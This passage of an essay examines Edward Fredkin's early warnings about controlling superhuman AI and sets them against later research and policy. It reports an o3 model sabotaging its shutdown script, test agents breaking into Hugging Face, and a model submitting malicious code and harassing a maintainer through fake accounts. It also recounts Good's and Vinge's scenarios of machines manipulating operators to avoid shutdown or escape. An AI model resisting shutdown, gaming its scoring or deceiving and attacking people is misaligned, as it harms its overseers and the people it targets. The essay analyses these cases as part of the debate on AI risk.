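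A model's written reasoning can drift away from ordinary English. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published passages in which OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in senses that readers could not reliably make out. But a wider OpenAI study that December found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer chains of thought made monitoring easier. In 2026 Chan and colleagues concluded that the existing data were not enough to determine whether oversight can keep up as AI speeds up research.

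AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human direction, mostly send one another messages in ordinary language, because that is what they learned. In a demonstration at a London hackathon in February 2025, two voice assistants on a phone call recognised each other as machines and switched from English to beeps. Their programmers had instructed them to switch, and captions showed what the beeps meant. The exchange looked like a first step towards Sam and George, but the beeps carried between 8 and 16 bytes a second, about as much as plain speech.

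Tianyu Fu and colleagues came closer to Fredkin's idea in October 2025. They connected two language models so that one passed its internal numbers to the other without turning them into words. The pair answered questions about twice as fast as when they exchanged text, and a little more accurately. Nobody can read such an exchange without translating it first. Developers have little reason to give up readable messages for a doubling in speed, but a larger gain would tempt them.

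## Whether people could control such machines, and the call to prepare

Fredkin did not mind that machines would outdo people. In lines Kurzweil quoted, he called it "kind of far fetched" that humans have to be the best in the universe. In McCorduck's interview, he worried about control. He expected machines with goals of their own, thought their owners could not keep them obedient or turn them off, and believed no law could stop somebody from building them. He concluded that the work should go on, but in a way that promised to be best for all of society, not just one "mad genius".

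### Machines with goals of their own

Fredkin told McCorduck that such machines would come "no matter what we do", then said there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but he didn't know. The two statements cannot both be strictly true. He may have meant that people could stop the machines in principle but would never accept what that would require, which is how he talked about a ban.

He expected trouble because a machine "a million times smarter than you" is very hard to keep as a slave. The word "slave" takes for granted that the machine wants something its owner does not, and intelligence alone doesn't produce such a conflict. Deep Blue had no ambitions outside chess. I. J. Good saw by 1959 that a great deal would depend on the machines' aims. A timeline of early arguments by lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes a passage in which Good expects either a utopia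 or the extermination of the human race, and says that the important thing will be to give the machines the aim of serving people. (Muehlhauser wrote under the name lukeprog.)

Fredkin's ratio of a million to one matters if people get that aim wrong. An owner may notice and correct the mistake in a machine slightly cleverer than he is, but a vastly cleverer one may control everything he sees. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the same ratio when he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free.

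In the printed passages, Fredkin doesn't explain where the wrong aims would come from. Minsky had suggested one route in Darrach's 1970 *Life* article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Programmers could make a computer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous computer could presumably write another program that overrode the test. This argument is weaker for a machine that cared about people, which would have a good reason to leave the test alone because removing it would lead to decisions the machine itself thought bad. The danger is real if the test is only an outside restraint on a machine that cares about something else.

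### The off switch

Fredkin said that pulling the plug was "no way out". A machine that smart could make sure nobody pulled it, "regardless of its real motives", and might do so by giving people "a few tidbits, like the cure for this and that". In his example, people leave the machine running because it is useful, not because it forces them to. They can't infer much about its motives from the cures, since a friendly machine and a hostile one would both provide them.

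Good had already published a similar argument in 1970. In his version, which lukeprog also quotes, the machine recommends its own operators, asks that they be paid well, and picks older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, makes its opponents look ridiculous and, if necessary, has them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

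Minsky gave a third reason the same year. According to Darrach, he said that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and that Americans would be at their mercy without the system. Minsky disowned the article's best-known forecast, so his exact words here are uncertain. But this argument is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on the machine being cunning. Darrach also reports Minsky saying that machines might keep us as pets if we are lucky, a joke that McCorduck remembers as Fredkin's. The two men were friends, and either could have got it from the other.

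Researchers have since tested whether models resist being switched off. In May 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems, warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and told it to allow this. In 7 of 100 runs o3 tampered with the shutdown script so that it could carry on. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded the model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. The researchers could still stop o3 at any time, because it had disabled one small script and did not control the computers it ran on.

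Another episode is closer to Fredkin's tidbits. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users had become attached to. They protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days and didn't remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o schemed to bring this about. A model that hospitals and banks depended on would be much harder to withdraw.

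### Why Fredkin thought a ban would fail

Fredkin thought a ban on AI research might work only if governments suddenly made any use of electricity a capital offence worldwide. "You can't license computers," he said. Because hardware was cheap, he expected someone somewhere to continue the work. He was certain that the Russians would, since they were working on AI "like crazy". He didn't think they were evil, only that they had realised the first person to build a powerful machine might be "some mad scientist living in the mountains of Ecuador".

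Fredkin was right that the Soviet Union was interested. The CIA reported in a now-declassified Cold War assessment that AI research there had substantial government and Party support, and that high-calibre scientists were introducing students to the field. But Wolfram retells Fredkin's stories about the trouble with the RYAD computers, Soviet copies of IBM machines. Factories shipped the components to a site where somebody was supposed to plug them together, and by Fredkin's account the big ones never worked. The two countries may also have had slightly different goals. *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a history based on the archives of the Academy of Sciences, cites research that found Soviet thinking about algorithms less mechanistic and more humanistic than the usual picture of the field.

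Biology in the same years offers evidence for and against Fredkin's view. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules in February 1975. So scientists could postpone dangerous work, at least for some months and while few laboratories could do it. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built up the largest programme in history to make them.

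Fredkin's remark about licences is sound for a computer that a paper boy can buy, but weaker for the computers that now train frontier models. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, which very few companies can make. The data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls and Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, so the controls have not worked as a ban. A government could still find and shut down the large data centres on its own territory.

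This would become harder with time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months because of better methods. At that pace, repeating a half-billion-dollar training run would cost about $3 million five years later, even if computers got no cheaper. A ban on large training runs might therefore delay progress by years, but probably not decades, unless it also slowed research into better methods.

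Fredkin thought that people would discover the man in Ecuador only through "another artificial intelligence doing the detection", so society would have to use AI to protect itself from AI. For now, people would be able to find him through his chip orders and electricity bills. Fredkin's idea applies better inside AI companies, where models already monitor other models' work because there is far too much for people to read.

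### What Fredkin did about it

In the printed passages, Fredkin asks people to be "reasonable about how you bring AI about" but proposes no institution, rule or research programme. He had prepared more concretely for nuclear war. According to Wolfram, he bought a Caribbean island in 1970, when he thought a third world war might be imminent, assuming that radioactive fallout would not reach it.

Fredkin put his money in AI towards speeding up progress. Besides the chess prize, he funded awards for computers that prove mathematical theorems. This fit his view that refusing to work on AI was the one thing people couldn't do, but it did nothing to make the machines safer.

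The best guide to what Fredkin meant by "best for all of society" is a set of letters he wrote in 1984 about relations between the superpowers, though they don't concern AI. The Reagan Library's *Fredkin Computer Exports to USSR*, a folder of White House papers, contains an appeal to Moscow and Washington that he signed as a concerned citizen of "Planet Earth". He argues that governments should examine every issue's consequences for all mankind before those for their own country. He suggests that each side appoint one person for private talks, and that they begin with small steps to reduce tension.

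In the same folder, Fredkin asked for quick permission to sell the Soviet Union 100 IBM personal computers, as a first step towards millions of them. He expected the machines to break the state's control over printing and copying. A few years earlier, he had warned that cheap computers would let anyone build AI and that the Russians were working hard on it. He probably saw no conflict between the warning and the sale, since he thought the hardware would soon be everywhere anyway.

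### What his contemporaries proposed

Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book, quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". McCorduck recalls that he opposed AI because he thought it could succeed. His objections began when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted to offer a therapy program to hospital patients who were lucky to see a psychiatrist once a month. McCorduck considered the book badly argued but concedes that Weizenbaum foresaw companies and governments using AI to track people.

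Fredkin replied that Weizenbaum was trying to bring "time to a halt". That is a fair answer to someone who wants all AI research to stop, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that people should keep certain decisions for themselves, however capable the machines become. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, but it is the kind of restraint Weizenbaum had in mind.

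Such restraint is a disadvantage when nations compete. In a 1966 passage reprinted by lukeprog, a writer named Cade argued that a nation that limited the information it gave its machines would get worse advice from them, but one that set no limits would in effect hand over the government to them. Cade expected the bolder nations to dominate the others, so eventually everyone would face the same choice.

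McCarthy suggested asking an artificial intelligence what to do. Fredkin objected that this "presumes the good guys have it first". His own point about the tidbits raises another difficulty, since people could rely on the advice only if they already knew that the machine meant well. OpenAI adopted a version of McCarthy's idea in July 2023, when it set up a team to build an automated researcher that would work on keeping more powerful AI under control. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company then had. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, but AI companies still pursue the approach. It has a better chance of working than McCarthy's version if people start with weaker models and check their results.

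Fredkin exaggerated when he complained that he could persuade nobody else in the field to worry as he did. In McCorduck's 1979 book, Minsky says that "a certain number of people" should be worrying about whether AI will be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. He adds that somebody who prepares decades ahead may be the only one able to help. In 1970, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, "again and again".

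Other colleagues, whom Fredkin doesn't name, got annoyed. Some told him that he was right but would do the world a great disservice by saying so, and some advised him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming. Those who advised waiting had a case, because nobody in 1975 knew what kind of program would succeed, and detailed safeguards for the wrong kind would have been useless. But much of what people needed to discuss, such as the off switch, did not depend on the kind of program. Fredkin thought that by the time AI was obviously coming it would be too late, because the machines would improve within hours. The slower rise since 2023 has given people more time than he expected.

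### Learning the wrong thing

Fredkin had come across a likely source of unwanted goals years before the interview. Half a century later, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It had learned to tell a picture of a field with army tanks from a picture of the same field without them. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. Perhaps the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin doesn't say that anybody checked, though teachers of AI have often told the story as a proven failure.

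The network in the story did exactly what its training rewarded, which was not what its makers wanted. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has the same worry about today's models. In November 2026, *Forbes Australia* reported his warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and Christiano thinks they are learning to game the grading. A network that mistakes sunshine for tanks merely fails on the next cloudy day, but an AI agent that has learned to pursue high scores can also deceive whoever awards them or try to take over the scoring. If models are learning to do this, their developers will have accidentally given them the independent goals Fredkin feared.

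Two incidents in July 2026 offer some evidence for this. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In the second, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

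Both incidents fall far short of what Fredkin described. They happened in security tests, which encourage aggressive behaviour, and the institute found that its own incident had done no harm. The agents used known kinds of trickery for short-term goals, and people later worked out what they had done. A machine a million times smarter than its investigators would presumably not have left such evidence. But the incidents support his more basic claim that machines can pursue goals their owners did not choose, and show that this can begin long before machines are smarter than we are.

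### Whether anyone prepared

In 1970 Good had proposed an association to consider the effects of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. No such association existed by then. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build AI and only later to study its dangers. McCorduck dates serious attention from philosophers to about 2010, when David Chalmers invited colleagues to respond to his scenarios for machines that overtake people. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned some of the worries into practical research problems, such as how to stop a system from getting a high score without doing its job.

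Governments waited longer, in effect following the advice of Fredkin's colleagues to wait until the need to prepare was obvious. Britain set up the first state AI safety institute in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared and almost half a century after Fredkin's interview.

Since August 2025, European Union law has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. California passed a narrower law that September, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

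Some companies have chosen to slow down slightly. On 30 November 2026 Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. The AI Futures Project calculated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. One company's pause achieves little while its own smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue.

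Countries have the same difficulty. In November 2023, 28 of them, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. At a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement. American officials and executives now talk about China much as Minsky talked about the Russians in 1970, except that they describe a gap of months.
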